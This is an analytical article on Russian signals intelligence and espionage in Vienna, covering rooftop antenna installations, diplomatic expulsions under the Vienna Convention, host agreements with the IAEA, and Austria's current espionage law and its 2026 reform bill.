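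Russia has similar equipment elsewhere. The investigation involving Gielewska and Panyi counted 182 antenna installations on 39 Russian buildings in Europe, according to Piekara's *Wiedeń jako rosyjski hub wywiadowczy w kontekście austriackiej neutralności* (2026). Yet in its report on 2024, the DSN calls Vienna one of the last remaining Russian signals intelligence sites in Europe. Both may be right, since an antenna can stay on a roof after the host country has expelled its operators. Moechel estimates that Donaustadt has at least 24 staff. The DSN attributes the Vienna stations to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and says they remained a central tool for collecting information in 2025.

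Observers have documented the growing number of dishes, their direction and their movements. From these they infer, quite reliably, which satellites the dishes face and, less directly, that Russia is intercepting the satellites' traffic. An unnamed European diplomat, who may have seen secret evidence, told the Financial Times that "we know" Russia has targeted NATO government and military communications. But the published evidence includes no intercepted messages, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the traffic Russia can read, or whether any of it belongs to the IAEA or the OSCE.

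### Doesn't every embassy have antennas?

Martin Kreutner, an Austrian security expert, objects to the focus on Russia. In a radio interview about the government's espionage bill, he said that almost every embassy has a forest of antennas on its roof, according to HeadTopics' *Österreich verschärft Spionagestrafen*. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, and its summary gets a politician's first name wrong, so the wording may not be exactly Kreutner's.

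He is right that an antenna on a roof proves very little, since many missions have dishes and counting them doesn't show where they point. But his objection does not explain the direction and movement of the Russian ones. According to HeadTopics, his point is that Russia is not the only danger, and he does not seem to mean that the Russian antennas are harmless. Western services also intercept signals from Austria. Vindobona's *Austria's Intelligence Services* describes a listening station on the Königswarte, a hill in Lower Austria, which opened in 1958 with some American funding and which the US National Security Agency uses together with Austrian services. An organisation in Vienna that encrypts its traffic only against Russia overlooks other services that may intercept it.

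### The Russian mission in Geneva

Swissinfo's *Russian mission installs more ‘spy’ antennas in Geneva, Swiss TV report claims* summarises a report by the Swiss public broadcaster RTS on the roofs of Russia's mission in Geneva, across the road from the UN's Palais des Nations. RTS compared current and archive images and found that most of the satellite dishes were new. The canton of Geneva requires special authorisation for any dish more than 90 cm across, and the mission had applied only once since 2006. RTS identified one authorised antenna and four without a permit, of which one went up between 2006 and 2009, another in 2012 and two more by 2024. The canton knew of no federal exemption and told RTS that the four were most likely illegal.

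Adrian Hänni, a historian of intelligence at the University of Graz, told RTS that these were "clearly antennas used for espionage", since ordinary diplomatic messages do not need such equipment. The Russian embassy replied that it "firmly disagrees", but did not explain what the dishes are for. It called the claims another attempt to demonise Russia and Russians, and said its diplomats were solely concerned with constructive cooperation with the Swiss authorities.

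The evidence that the Geneva dishes are used for spying is weaker than the evidence in Vienna. A missing building permit is a planning offence, and a mission might not apply for one because it does not want to give the canton technical drawings. RTS's findings concern the dishes' size, age and permits, while the claim that they are for spying rests on Hänni's judgement. Testing that claim would require measuring where the dishes point over several months, as the engineers did in Vienna.

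### Three installations fewer

In March 2026 the Austrian foreign ministry announced that it was pressing the Russian embassy to thin out the "forest of antennas", according to Kurier's *Außenministerium will gegen russische Spionageanlage in Wien vorgehen*. Early in May it expelled three embassy staff whom media reports linked to the satellite spying, after Moscow declined to waive their immunity. Russia then took down three installations. Kleine Zeitung's *Antennen auf Gebäuden der russischen Vertretung in Wien abgebaut* reports that they were among 20 on the roof of the mission in Donaustadt, and that the ministry confirmed this. Trend places them on the embassy, probably by mistake.

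By the ministry's own figures, 17 of the 20 installations in Donaustadt stayed in place, although Vindobona's *A Blow to "Antennenwald"* describes a dense forest of dishes that had recently vanished from both sites. The intelligence historian Thomas Riegler called the removal a "symbolic" but clear success for the foreign minister. How much Russia lost in practice depends on what the three removed dishes were receiving. If the remaining dishes turn as often as Moechel reports, their operators can point one at any satellite the removed dishes had covered.

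## What can a host state do about an accredited spy?

The three embassy staff whom Austria linked to the antennas went home without facing a court. The *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (text from the Centre for International Law, 1961) gives diplomats no right to spy. Article 3 allows a mission to study conditions in the host country only "by all lawful means", and article 41 requires diplomats to respect the host's laws and bars them from using the mission's premises for purposes incompatible with its work. But article 29 forbids the host to arrest diplomats, and article 31 protects them from criminal trial. The host can therefore mostly just decide whether they come and how long they stay.

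### Before the officer arrives

A host's mildest option is to keep a suspected officer out. Under article 4, the sending state needs the host's approval before it appoints an ambassador, and the host need not give a reason for refusing. Article 7 lets the sending state choose the rest of its staff freely, except that the host may ask to approve military attachés beforehand. Article 9 still allows the host to reject any of the staff before they arrive, and it can also refuse them a visa. The post then stays empty until the sending state proposes someone else, and the public usually hears nothing about it.

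Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said in November 2026 that her ministry had refused visas in 63 cases since the governing coalition took office in March 2025, according to Trend. *Russland droht Österreich*, published by 5min.at, reports about 70 cases since spring 2022 in which Austria refused Russian diplomats entry or accreditation. If both figures count the same thing, Austria refused only about seven cases in the first three years and 63 in the next twenty months. The figures may not be comparable, since Trend does not limit the 63 to Russians. Austria's policy has probably become much stricter, but the figures don't show by how much.

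Switzerland's figures, one in 2021 and six in 2022, count only what its intelligence service recommended, and the foreign ministry may have decided otherwise.

A host can also limit a mission's size. Under article 11, if the two states have not agreed on a size, the host may insist on one it considers "reasonable and normal" for local conditions and the mission's needs. It may refuse a whole category of officials too, provided it treats all countries alike. Article 47 bans discrimination between states but makes an exception for reciprocity. If Russia applies a rule restrictively to the Austrian embassy in Moscow, Austria may do the same to the Russian embassy in Vienna.

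A rule of equal numbers would drastically shrink the Russian embassy in Vienna. Russia had 273 accredited diplomats in the city in early 2024, including those at international organisations, while only 15 Austrian diplomats worked in Moscow that year, according to 5min.at. The rule might not affect Russia's missions to the organisations, because article 11 covers missions to the host state.

### Watching, warning and a private word

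Once an officer has arrived, the host's security service can watch him. The Convention does not forbid it to follow him through the streets or photograph the people he meets. Article 30 protects his home, papers and correspondence, so the service may not search his flat while he is out. Articles 24 and 27 protect the mission's archives and official correspondence. Article 26 obliges the host to let him travel, except in areas that it closes for reasons of national security.

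Surveillance often harms an officer's agents, whom the police can arrest, more than the officer himself. A host may therefore prefer to leave a known officer in place for a year to find out who his agents are. Some of the information he collects during that time will reach his government.

A host state can also warn the people an officer might approach. In mid-August 2026, the Austrian defence ministry emailed soldiers and militia members the names and photographs of 21 suspected Russian agents, according to Voice of Vienna's *Austria Expels Four Russian Diplomats Over Suspected Espionage*. The list drew on leaked data that Proekt, a Russian exile outlet, had published. Soldiers responded with tips, and by October the government had enough evidence to expel three people on the list. Such a warning takes little effort, but the officers may also learn from it that the host knows about them.

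A host that wants an officer gone without a public dispute can ask the ambassador to send him home. The Convention has no article on such requests and doesn't need one, because a state can recall its own diplomats at any time. Both governments avoid embarrassment, and the sending state has less reason to retaliate. But other countries may never hear why he left, so his government could post him to another capital with a clean record.

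Switzerland seems to prefer expelling accredited spies discreetly, if Blick's report of such expulsions is right. The Federal Intelligence Service had counted no expulsions by June 2022, but it may have meant only formal ones, or the discreet ones may have come later.

### Persona non grata

Article 9 gives the host its strongest power, which is to declare a diplomat persona non grata at any time and without giving a reason. The host can declare a technician or an archivist "not acceptable", which has the same effect. The sending state must then recall the person or end his functions at the mission. If it fails to do either within a reasonable period, the host can refuse to recognise him as a member of the mission.

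Under article 39, a diplomat declared persona non grata normally keeps his immunity until he leaves or has had a reasonable time to do so. In February 2023, Austria gave four Russian diplomats one week to leave, according to DW's *Austria expels four Russian diplomats* (2023). Jurnalul's *Patru diplomați ruși, declarați persona non grata de autoritățile din Austria* describes the procedure as a way of removing immunity, but the declaration doesn't remove it immediately.

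The table adds a 2025 case to 5min.at's chronology. In that case, Austria expelled a diplomat who had been meeting a former senior manager of the oil company OMV, according to Digi24's *„Este inadmisibil”. Scandal diplomatic uriaș între Viena și Moscova*. Russia then expelled an Austrian embassy employee, Vienna.at's *After Russian OMV Espionage* reports.

| Austrian expulsions | Russians expelled | Austrians expelled in return |
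|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 1 |
| April 2022 | 4 | 4 |
| February 2023 | 4 | 4 |
| March 2024 | 2 | 1 |
| September 2025 | 1 | 1 |
| May 2026 | 3 | none listed |
| October 2026 | 4 | 4 |

The expulsions in the table add up to 19 Russians since 2020, or 18 since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Murphy (2026), in *Austria expels four Vienna-based Russian diplomats on security grounds*, counts 18 since 2020, apparently because he omits the OMV case. The foreign minister's figure of eight expulsions since March 2025 includes that case. An older total of 14, which many reports repeat, predates the October round. The table shows that Austria expelled eight Russians in the first eighteen months of the war, twice as many as Belsat counted.

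Although the Convention requires no proof, ministries want some before they act. Voice of Vienna, citing the magazine profil, reports that a disagreement between the Austrian defence and foreign ministries over whether the material against the October group was strong enough delayed the decision. If the host expels the wrong person, it damages an innocent diplomat's career and probably loses one of its own diplomats in return, while the real officer stays.

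### Austria asks Russia to waive immunity

Article 32 allows only the sending state to waive a diplomat's immunity, and it must do so expressly. In April 2026, Austria asked Russia to waive the immunity of the three embassy employees so that Austria could investigate them for crimes. Russia ignored the request, according to a Die Presse report that Digi24 cites.

Austria then declared the three persona non grata in mid-April, according to Vindobona's *Austria Expels Three Suspected Russian Spies Disguised as Diplomats*, and they had already left when the government announced the decision on 4 May. The official reason was the "antenna forest" on the roofs of diplomatic buildings, according to Reuters' *Austria expels three Russian diplomats over signals spying* (2026). The Russian embassy complained that Austria had shown no evidence of a breach of the Convention. It also claimed that the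 decision affected Russia's OSCE mission as well as the embassy, according to The Insider's *Austria expels three Russian diplomats*, but Austrian media described all three as embassy employees.

The Austrians can hardly have expected a waiver, because a government has little reason to hand over an officer who was following its orders and could describe its methods in court. But a request takes little effort, and a refusal makes the expulsion easier to defend. Even with a waiver, prosecutors might have struggled to convict anyone, because Austrian law punished spying only when it was directed against Austria, and these satellites carry traffic between Africa and Europe.

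The dishes were also difficult to deal with. Article 27 requires the host's consent for a wireless transmitter, but not for a dish that only receives. Austria could argue that using the roof for interception breached article 41, but article 22 still barred its officials from the roof, so it had to press Russia to take the equipment down.

### When a host can prosecute

Some people at a mission have less than full diplomatic immunity. Under article 37, a driver or cleaner from abroad has immunity only for acts in the course of their duties. Article 38 gives a diplomat who is a citizen or permanent resident of the host country immunity only for official acts. An intelligence officer who enters as a businessman or tourist, without accreditation, usually has no immunity.

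A former diplomat is a harder case. Article 39 ends his general immunity after he leaves but preserves it for acts he performed "in the exercise of his functions as a member of the mission". If he bribed a translator in 2024 and came back on holiday in 2028, prosecutors could argue that bribery was never among the mission's functions, since article 3 allows a mission to gather information only by lawful means. His lawyers could answer that the act was official, even if illegal, because he acted for his state and on its orders.

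### Why delegates are harder to remove

Unlike an embassy diplomat, a delegate to the IAEA is accredited to the agency rather than to Austria. Austria has promised the agency that it will let delegates do their work, including those from countries it dislikes. Without that promise, Austria could influence a vote by refusing visas to one side.

Under section 27 of the *1957 Agreement Between the IAEA and the Republic of Austria* (Centre for International Law, 1957), Austria must help resident representatives, their staff and their families to enter the country, and must issue any visas free of charge and as promptly as possible. It may not keep any of them out, or make them leave, because of anything they do in their official capacity towards the agency. It may require anyone in this group to leave only if that person has abused the right of residence.

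Austria's foreign minister must approve the removal of a delegate or agency employee. Before approving a delegate's removal, the minister must consult the delegate's government. For an agency employee, the minister must consult the agency's Director General, who may appear in the expulsion proceedings on the employee's behalf. Delegates and senior agency officials with diplomatic privileges are also protected by the customary procedure for embassy diplomats of similar rank.

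Austria can declare a delegate persona non grata, but it needs a reason, which it would not need for an embassy diplomat. The reference to customary procedure probably does not let Austria withhold that reason, because the requirement of abuse would then have almost no effect. Paying a translator for inspection files is plainly an abuse, but asking the inspectors a great many questions in committee is part of a delegate's job, even if his intelligence service wrote the questions.

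Keeping a suspected officer out is legally even harder. The exception for abuse covers people already in Austria. Section 27 allows the authorities to ask for evidence that a newcomer is a delegate, but gives them no express right to refuse him because Poland expelled him as a spy. Austria might invoke a general right to protect its security. The published refusal figures do not separate embassy staff from delegates, so they don't show how often it has tried this.

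However, Austria has expelled delegates. Two of the four Russians it expelled in February 2023 worked at the mission to the UN. According to Jurnalul, the foreign ministry said these two had acted in a way incompatible with the agreement between the UN and Austria, while for the two embassy employees it cited their diplomatic status. In October 2026 Austria expelled three Russian embassy diplomats and a member of Russia's OSCE delegation who dealt with military security and arms control. Voice of Vienna reports that it again relied on the organisation's headquarters agreement for the delegate, and on article 9 for the diplomats. All three expelled delegates represented Russia, at a time of very bad relations.

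The Netherlands has its own agreement with the OPCW, and Switzerland has one with the UN. The IAEA's terms do not bind either country. A new organisation would have to negotiate terms with its host, including what counts as abuse and who must be consulted.

States did try to write common rules for such missions. A conference in Vienna adopted a convention in 1975 by 57 votes to one, with 15 abstentions, according to *The 1975 Vienna Convention on the Representation of States* (1976). Vanuatu's parliament approved ratification in 2019, and the copy attached to PacLII's *Act No. 26 of 2019* (2019) is still marked "Not yet in force". In any case, the convention applies only where the host state has accepted it, under article 2 as printed in East Germany's law gazette, *Gesetzblatt der DDR* (1977). Austria has accordingly relied on its agreements with the organisations when expelling delegates.

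### Why the police stay outside

The IAEA's headquarters is on Austrian soil. Under section 7 of the agency's agreement with Austria, Austrian law generally applies inside, and Austrian courts have jurisdiction over what happens there, except where the agreement provides otherwise. But section 9 forbids Austrian officials to enter on duty without the consent of the Director General, who can set conditions, so a detective who believes that an employee is copying inspection files cannot simply go in and seize the computer.

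The host state cannot tap the agency's lines to look for a spy. Section 15 protects the agency's official communications from any interception, and section 21 protects its archives wherever they are. These rules exist because the host is also a member state with interests of its own. If Austrian police could search the inspectors' offices for a Russian spy, they could also read the inspectors' files, and other governments would have to trust them not to.

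The agency can let the Austrian authorities into its building. Section 9 requires it to prevent people from using the building to escape arrest, and section 40 obliges it and its officials to cooperate with the authorities. Much therefore depends on whether the agency's own security staff notice a leak and are willing to report it. An organisation may hesitate because a public investigation would show member states that their secrets are not safe with it.

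Most agency officials have less immunity than diplomats. Section 38 protects them from legal process only for what they say and do in their official capacity. Officials at the senior professional grade of P-5 and above have full diplomatic privileges, which the agency and Austria can agree to extend to some others. Police could therefore arrest a mid-level inspector outside the building for selling files, if Austrian law made that a crime. The agency must waive an official's immunity where it impedes justice and waiving it would not harm the agency's interests. For a delegate, section 36 leaves that judgement to his own government.

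Under the UN's 1995 agreement with Austria, a UN official may speak to a detained staff member and provide legal or medical help, according to a press release by the United Nations (1995). The UN had sometimes learned of arrests of its staff from the news.

Austria's duty to protect the IAEA headquarters is old-fashioned by comparison. Section 10 obliges it to guard against intruders and disturbances nearby and to provide police at the boundary, but does not mention espionage. Section 11 might help a little, because it requires reasonable steps to stop the use of neighbouring buildings from obstructing the agency's purposes. A lawyer could argue that this covers interception from a nearby roof, but if the roof belongs to a foreign mission, Austria would still have to ask that mission to take its equipment down.

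### What expulsions cost

Governments usually answer an expulsion with one of their own. Russia responded to Austria's four expulsions of February 2023 by expelling four Austrian diplomats (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Moscow deports four Austrian diplomats in tit-for-tat move*, 2023). An equal exchange hurts the smaller mission more. Four people are about 1.5 per cent of Russia's 273 diplomats in Vienna, but more than a quarter of Austria's 15 in Moscow. Austria may lose the only person in its embassy who knows a particular ministry or region well, while Russia still has dozens of other officers in Vienna.

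Russia can also choose whom to expel. On 28 October 2026 it ordered out four Austrian trade delegates, whose work matters to Austrian companies. On 7 November its deputy foreign minister, Dmitri Ljubinski, threatened further measures that would be "inevitably painful", according to Vindobona's *No More “Island of Spies”*. Ljubinski had been ambassador in Vienna for ten years, so he presumably knows which measures would hurt Austria most.

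In *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, the law professor Eileen Denza credits reciprocity with much of the treaty's success, since every government that hosts diplomats also has diplomats abroad who need protection. Fear of retaliation keeps Austrian diplomats in Moscow out of prison, but it also makes Austria hesitate before expelling a Russian diplomat.

The sending state can also replace the officer it has lost. The host knows the first officer's face, habits and perhaps some of his contacts, and it may need a year to learn as much about his successor. This is a good argument for leaving some officers in place under surveillance, but only if the host has enough people to watch them, since identifying an officer doesn't make him less dangerous if nobody is following him.

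A host state can reduce a mission further by refusing replacements. The number of accredited Russian diplomats in Austria has fallen by 23 per cent since 2022, according to Vindobona. If the 2022 total was close to the 273 of early 2024, the fall is about 63 people, and the 18 expulsions since the invasion explain less than a third of it. Refused visas and posts that Russia left empty probably account for most of the rest. The Wall Street Journal's sources described an increase in Russian state employees between 2022 and 2024, which is consistent with this fall only if most of the newcomers were not diplomats or the big reductions came later.

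The Dutch expelled 17 intelligence officers in one day in March 2022, almost as many as Austria has expelled in all its rounds since the invasion. They had already sent home four Russian officers in 2018 after an operation against the OPCW. Expelling a whole group at once disrupts a station more than removing a few people every year, because the remaining officers cannot easily take over everyone's agents. But the host must identify the group first. Switzerland's quieter practice protects its embassy in Moscow and its role as a go-between, but the number of Russian officers in Switzerland stayed stable.

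Russia has appealed to the same role in Austria. After the expulsions of February 2023, its foreign ministry said that Austria had damaged its own international reputation as an impartial state and a forum for diplomacy. The argument serves Russia's interests, but hosts take it seriously because talks between adversaries can move to another city. Meinl-Reisinger argues instead that the spying itself threatens Austria's reputation as a seat of the UN. Her view is more persuasive for a body that handles secret inspection findings, because member states can replace an expelled delegate within months but cannot make a leaked finding secret again.

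## What does Austrian law punish, and what would the 2026 bill change?

An expelled intelligence officer usually leaves agents behind. Few of them have immunity for spying, so Austria can try them if what they did is a crime there. It has long been doubtful whether selling papers from the IAEA is a crime in Austria. A bill that the cabinet approved on 11 November 2026 would make it one, but parliament has not yet passed it, so the older provisions still apply.

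Those provisions leave most spying on other states or international organisations unpunished, but the Criminal Code has contained an important exception since 1975. The common summary that spying in Austria is legal unless it targets Austria leaves out this exception. So does the claim in *Gegenwehr Spionage* (Krisper, 2024), an opposition motion in parliament, that espionage against other states or international organisations went unpunished.

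### The offences in force

Section 256 of the Criminal Code applies to anyone who sets up, runs or in any way supports a secret intelligence service "to the detriment of the Republic of Austria". The penalty is six months to five years in prison, and the current version has been in force since 1 December 2021, according to JUSLINE's *§ 256 StGB Geheimer Nachrichtendienst zum Nachteil Österreichs*.

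Under the section, a prosecutor has to prove that the accused ran or helped a secret service and that this was to Austria's detriment. The section does not mention stealing documents or passing on information. Help can take many forms, so the section can cover a courier who carries cash or a landlord who knowingly lends a flat for meetings. A clerk who steals a file to embarrass his boss isn't helping a secret service, though he may be guilty of something else.

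The exception is section 319, which punishes anyone who, inside Austria, sets up, runs or supports a military intelligence service for a foreign power or for a supranational or intergovernmental body. The maximum sentence is two years, and the text in JUSLINE's *§ 319 StGB Militärischer Nachrichtendienst für einen fremden Staat* does not require that Austria be harmed. "Intergovernmental body" refers to the body that the service works for, so the section could apply to someone who gathers military information in Vienna for NATO, but it does not protect the IAEA from theft.

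Austria's Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof, OGH) said that an older version of this offence was meant to stop foreign military intelligence services from carrying out unwanted activities on Austrian soil that were not directed against Austria (OGH, 1972). Austria had good reason for such a rule as a neutral country between two armed blocs.

Section 319 does not apply to spying that takes place entirely abroad. In VwGH (1992), Austria's Administrative Court considered the case of a foreigner whom German prosecutors had charged with spying on West Germany for sixteen years. The court held that this was not a crime in Austria, and nothing in the file suggested that he had also been active on Austrian territory. The German charge alone therefore did not justify a residence ban. According to the summary on gesetzefinden.at, Austria could not have extradited him for the offence either. The wording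 of section 319 has not changed since the ruling.

Section 319 does not specify what makes an intelligence service "military". If the word refers to the information collected, the section covers even a civilian service that gathers data on tanks. If it refers to the employer, the section covers Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, but not its civilian foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The difference could have mattered if Russia had waived the immunity of the three embassy staff whom Austria linked to the rooftop antennas. If they were intercepting military traffic for the SVR, section 319 would have covered them only under the first reading.

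Section 254 also makes it a crime to obtain an Austrian state secret in order to pass it to a foreign power, an intergovernmental body or the public and so seriously endanger Austria's defence or foreign relations. The penalty is again six months to five years, and JUSLINE's *§ 254 StGB Ausspähung von Staatsgeheimnissen* shows that foreign relations include those with intergovernmental bodies. The section might therefore cover a secret Austrian paper about negotiations with the IAEA, but it generally wouldn't cover the agency's own inspection file, because that isn't an Austrian state secret.

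### What counts as detriment to Austria

The main ruling on section 256 concerns an officer in Vienna's state police, the department that dealt with political crime and espionage. Between 1975 and 1980 he told Romanian intelligence officers whether his department was interested in them. He also gave them confidential material about wanted terrorists, information about a couple who looked after Romanian refugees, details of how the police guarded embassies, and descriptions of the personal circumstances of the two colleagues who worked on Romania. A jury convicted him unanimously.

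He argued on appeal that some of his reports could not have betrayed any secrets, because he had had nothing to report. The judges answered in OGH (1982) that a foreign service may be very interested in facts that are not secret, especially once it has put them together, and that disclosing them can harm Austria. Section 256 applies if the information passed to the foreign service violates "concrete and vital interests" of Austria, even if no state secret is betrayed. The court upheld the conviction but reduced the sentence from two years to fifteen months, because he was 59 and had no criminal record.

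That test gives prosecutors some room in cases involving international organisations. They could argue that Austria has a vital interest in remaining the seat of the IAEA, and that a spy inside the agency damages that interest. But the harm to Austria was easy to see in the police officer's case, because he had betrayed his own department. Harm to a vital Austrian interest is much less obvious when somebody copies an inspector's notes on a reactor in Asia.

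A later case shows how uncertain the outcome of a trial can be. In October 1998 a Vienna jury tried a man who had been third secretary at the Czechoslovak embassy until June 1990. Prosecutors accused him of being a case officer for the StB, communist Czechoslovakia's security service, from the end of 1986 to the end of 1989. His alleged agent was the sacristan of the Karlskirche, a well-known Vienna church. The sacristan reported on Czech émigrés close to the Catholic Church or to Charter 77, a human-rights movement, and on Austrians who helped them. According to the indictment, the diplomat added what he had heard in his own conversations and sent everything to Prague in the diplomatic mail.

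An Austrian court had already convicted the sacristan, but the jury acquitted the diplomat. The prosecutors challenged the judge's instructions to the jury, and the Supreme Court rejected their challenge in OGH (1999). The decision does not settle whether the man was a spy. The jurors simply answered no to the main question, so it doesn't show whether they doubted his role, his intent or the harm to Austria. It doesn't discuss the immunity of former diplomats either, but it does show that Austrian prosecutors have brought a former diplomat before a jury more than eight years after he left his post.

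Following a legal commentary, the judge told the jurors that the secret service's existence had to be detrimental to Austria, but that each piece of information did not have to be. Russia's services spy on Austria as well as on international organisations. On this reading, a translator who sells IAEA papers to the SVR could be guilty under section 256 even if the papers have nothing to do with Austria, because she is supporting a service that works against Austria.

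A careful prosecutor would hesitate to rely on it. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint about the sentence without testing it on a case like the translator's, and in 1982 the court had looked at the harm the information did. Intent would be another difficulty. The jurors in 1998 heard that the accused must have acted with at least conditional intent on every element of the offence, meaning that he seriously considered each one possible and accepted it. The translator could say it had never occurred to her that her buyer also spied on Austria.

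### From the first motions to the bill

Parliament has been discussing a change since February 2021, when the liberal NEOS party, then in opposition, submitted a motion for stronger laws against espionage together with the Social Democrats (SPÖ) and the right-wing Freedom Party (FPÖ). After parliament postponed it, NEOS MP Krisper and her colleagues proposed an amendment to section 256 in March 2023. It would have added "a foreign state or an international organisation" after the mention of the Republic of Austria and kept the existing penalties (Parlament Österreich, *Textgegenüberstellung zum Initiativantrag*, 2023).

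This offence would have been so broad that a CIA officer who met a Russian source in a Viennese café would have broken Austrian law, as would a Russian officer who met an American one. The justice committee postponed the proposal twice. In April 2024, Krisper asked the government in a new motion to present its own bill covering spying not aimed directly at Austria.

By then the justice minister had announced a reform of section 256. The announcement came amid press coverage of Egisto Ott, a former officer of the domestic security service whom investigators suspected of passing sensitive data to Russian intelligence. The governing parties, the conservative People's Party (ÖVP) and the Greens, could not agree on a text. According to Kurier's *Justizministerium plant strengere Regeln gegen Spionage*, the ministry issued only a decree, which told prosecutors to pursue espionage even where it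 did not directly harm Austria.

Such a decree can change which cases prosecutors open, but it cannot create a crime, because Austrian courts may convict only under a statute. Prosecutors presumably still have to show indirect harm to Austria, for instance to its security or its position as a host, and the decree does not help them if a judge finds that harm too remote.

Under the present coalition of ÖVP, SPÖ and NEOS, the Justice Ministry completed a draft "Criminal Espionage Act 2026" on 9 March 2026, and the weekly Falter soon obtained it. In August it was still stuck in coalition talks. According to News' *Spionagegesetz lässt auf sich warten*, people in government told the Austrian news agency APA that the ÖVP had tied the draft to a law on the powers of the military intelligence services. The Defence Ministry was vague about whether the two were linked. The cabinet approved the espionage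 bill in November without settling the dispute over the military services.

The government announced the decision before it published the text. A day later Alma Zadić of the Greens, who had been justice minister when the earlier reform failed, complained that people could still read only the government's flattering version, according to Heute's *Unredlich*. The text was out for public consultation by 13 November. A foreign ministry spokesperson expected parliament to pass the bill early in 2027 and the law to take effect that February, according to ERR's *Austria muudab Vene spionaaži piiramiseks seadusi*, which cites Politico. Parliament can still change the wording before then.

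### What the bill contains

Much of the newspaper reporting on the bill's wording relies on the leaked March draft. Two press releases by the FPÖ, which opposes the bill, quote the consultation text itself: FPÖ's *Nicht echte Spione, sondern Oppositionelle, Aufdecker, Regierungs-und EU-Kritiker* (2026) and FPÖ's *Das geplante Spionagegesetz ist ein Anschlag auf die Rede-, Äußerungs- und Pressefreiheit* (2026). The party chose passages that suited its argument, but they show that the most disputed definition in the March draft remained after months of negotiation.

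The table below compares the bill's main changes with current law. The figures for the bill come from Trend and Heute's *Kommt ganz sicher nicht*.

| Conduct | Law in force | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Running or supporting a secret service to Austria's detriment | 6 months to 5 years | 6 months to 10 years |
| Spying to the detriment of an EU body or an international organisation seated in Austria | no specific offence | up to 5 years |
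| Running or supporting a foreign military intelligence service in Austria | up to 2 years | higher penalty |
| Recruiting agents, or letting oneself be recruited | no specific offence | new offence |

Heute's *A bisserl absurd* gives ten years as the maximum sentence for spying on international organisations. Other reports, including another in Heute, give five, so the newspaper probably confused this maximum with the one for spying on Austria.

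The bill would add the offence against organisations as a new section 319a. The March draft covered EU institutions and agencies, plus other supranational or intergovernmental bodies with their seat in Austria. Only the non-EU bodies needed a seat in Austria, so the offence could protect the European Commission in Brussels as well as the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency in Vienna. The draft did not list organisations by name, so an AI inspectorate would be protected as soon as it had its seat in Austria, provided that governments set it up as an intergovernmental body and not as, say, a private foundation.

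Some bodies of interest to spies in Vienna have no seat there. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, has only a contact point at Japan's mission, so the offence would probably not cover it. It is also unclear how much of a presence an organisation needs in Austria to be covered. ERR describes the bill as covering bodies with their headquarters or a representation in the country, while the March draft and the Austrian reports refer only to a seat. An inspectorate based in Geneva with a small office in Vienna would need to know which wording parliament had adopted.

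Reports also disagree about foreign states. ERR writes that the present law does not cover spying on other states or on international organisations and that the government wants to close this gap, which could mean that the bill covers both. But the proposed penalties in the same article cover only spying on EU institutions, international organisations and Austria itself, as they do in the Austrian newspapers. The government therefore probably did not adopt the "foreign state" wording of 2023. In that case, spying on Germany or Poland would be a crime only where another part of the law applied, such as section 319.

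This leaves a gap in the protection of negotiations. If a Russian officer pays a secretary at another country's OSCE mission for its negotiating instructions, the victim is primarily that country. A prosecutor would have to argue that the spying also harmed the OSCE, perhaps because delegates cannot negotiate properly if one of them knows everyone else's limits. A judge might well accept this, but the argument is harder to make than for a document stolen from the OSCE secretariat.

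The bill would widen the meaning of detriment in the offence of spying on Austria. An act would count if it could endanger Austria's reputation, security, prosperity or "other concrete and significant interests". The Supreme Court's 1982 test was whether the information violated vital interests, whereas under the bill a risk of harm to significant interests would be enough.

Examples in the official explanatory notes, as the FPÖ quotes them, include sabotage, disinformation campaigns and targeted influence on decision-makers in politics and business. According to Heute, the bill also covers persecuting dissidents for foreign states. Prosecutors accused the Czechoslovak third secretary of something close to this, and under the new definition they might have less to argue about how such conduct harmed Austria.

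The bill's recruitment offences are aimed at disposable agents. At present, police who find a message offering someone €200 to photograph a railway yard may have to wait until that person has done something that helps the intelligence service. If recruiting and letting oneself be recruited were crimes, police could act once the recruiter and the recruit had agreed. The bill would also raise the penalties for damaging property or data and for disrupting computer systems on behalf of foreign services.

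Disposable agents who do not know their real employer could be difficult to convict. If the new offences require at least conditional intent, as section 256 does, someone who believes he is taking pictures for an estate agent is innocent, but he is guilty if he suspects a foreign intelligence service and takes the money anyway. Prosecutors will often need his chat messages to establish what he suspected.

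### Four cases

A clerk in an Austrian ministry who copies files for a Russian intelligence officer already commits a crime under section 256, and section 254 may also apply if the files contain state secrets. The bill would double the maximum sentence under section 256 to ten years. It is uncertain how much longer the clerk would spend in prison. The police officer who helped the Romanians for five years received fifteen months, even though the court considered his abuse of his official position an aggravating factor.

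The change is much bigger for a translator who copies IAEA papers for money. Under present law, the prosecutor must either connect her spying to Austria's interests or find an ordinary crime to charge, such as bribery or breaking into a computer. Under section 319a, harm to the agency would be enough, and she could go to prison for up to five years. The bill would not change the agency's immunities, so the police would still need its consent to search her office. The new offence could not apply to anything she did before it took effect, so papers she copied in December 2026 would still fall under the old law.

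A third person works for Russian military intelligence from a flat in Vienna, compiling a list of arms deliveries to Poland. None of the information concerns Austria, but section 319 exists for such cases, and he faces up to two years in prison. The bill would raise that maximum. Section 319 would not apply if he did the same work in Warsaw. If he stayed in Vienna but collected Poland's plans for a trade negotiation instead, he would probably commit no offence, now or under the bill, unless the plans came from an EU institution or the spying also harmed Austria.

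The translator's handler, an accredited diplomat at the Russian embassy, would also break the new law by running her and probably by recruiting her. As before, his immunity would protect him from trial and he would go home.

The bill could still make his work harder. If the police arrest the translator, he loses a source he spent many months cultivating, and she may tell them how he contacted and paid her. Austria could use her evidence to justify expelling him. The evidence would be particularly useful if he worked at the mission to the IAEA instead of the embassy, because Austria would then have to show that he had abused his right of residence, which is easier if what he did is also a crime.

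### Could the law be used against journalists?

The loudest objection concerns freedom of speech. In April, a speaker in the upper house of parliament was already quoting the leaked definition with alarm (Bundesrat, 2026). The FPÖ argues that "reputation" and "prosperity" are too vague for a criminal statute because the Austrian constitution requires crimes to be clearly defined. The party says that if officials can also decide what counts as disinformation, they can prosecute their critics.

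The FPÖ's constitutional spokesman, Michael Schilchegger, gives an example from September 2025. The party warned that sensitive data on about 35,000 police officers had leaked, and the Interior Ministry accused it of running a disinformation campaign. Falter later confirmed the leak, according to Schilchegger. He fears that opposition politicians could end up in court for that kind of criticism.

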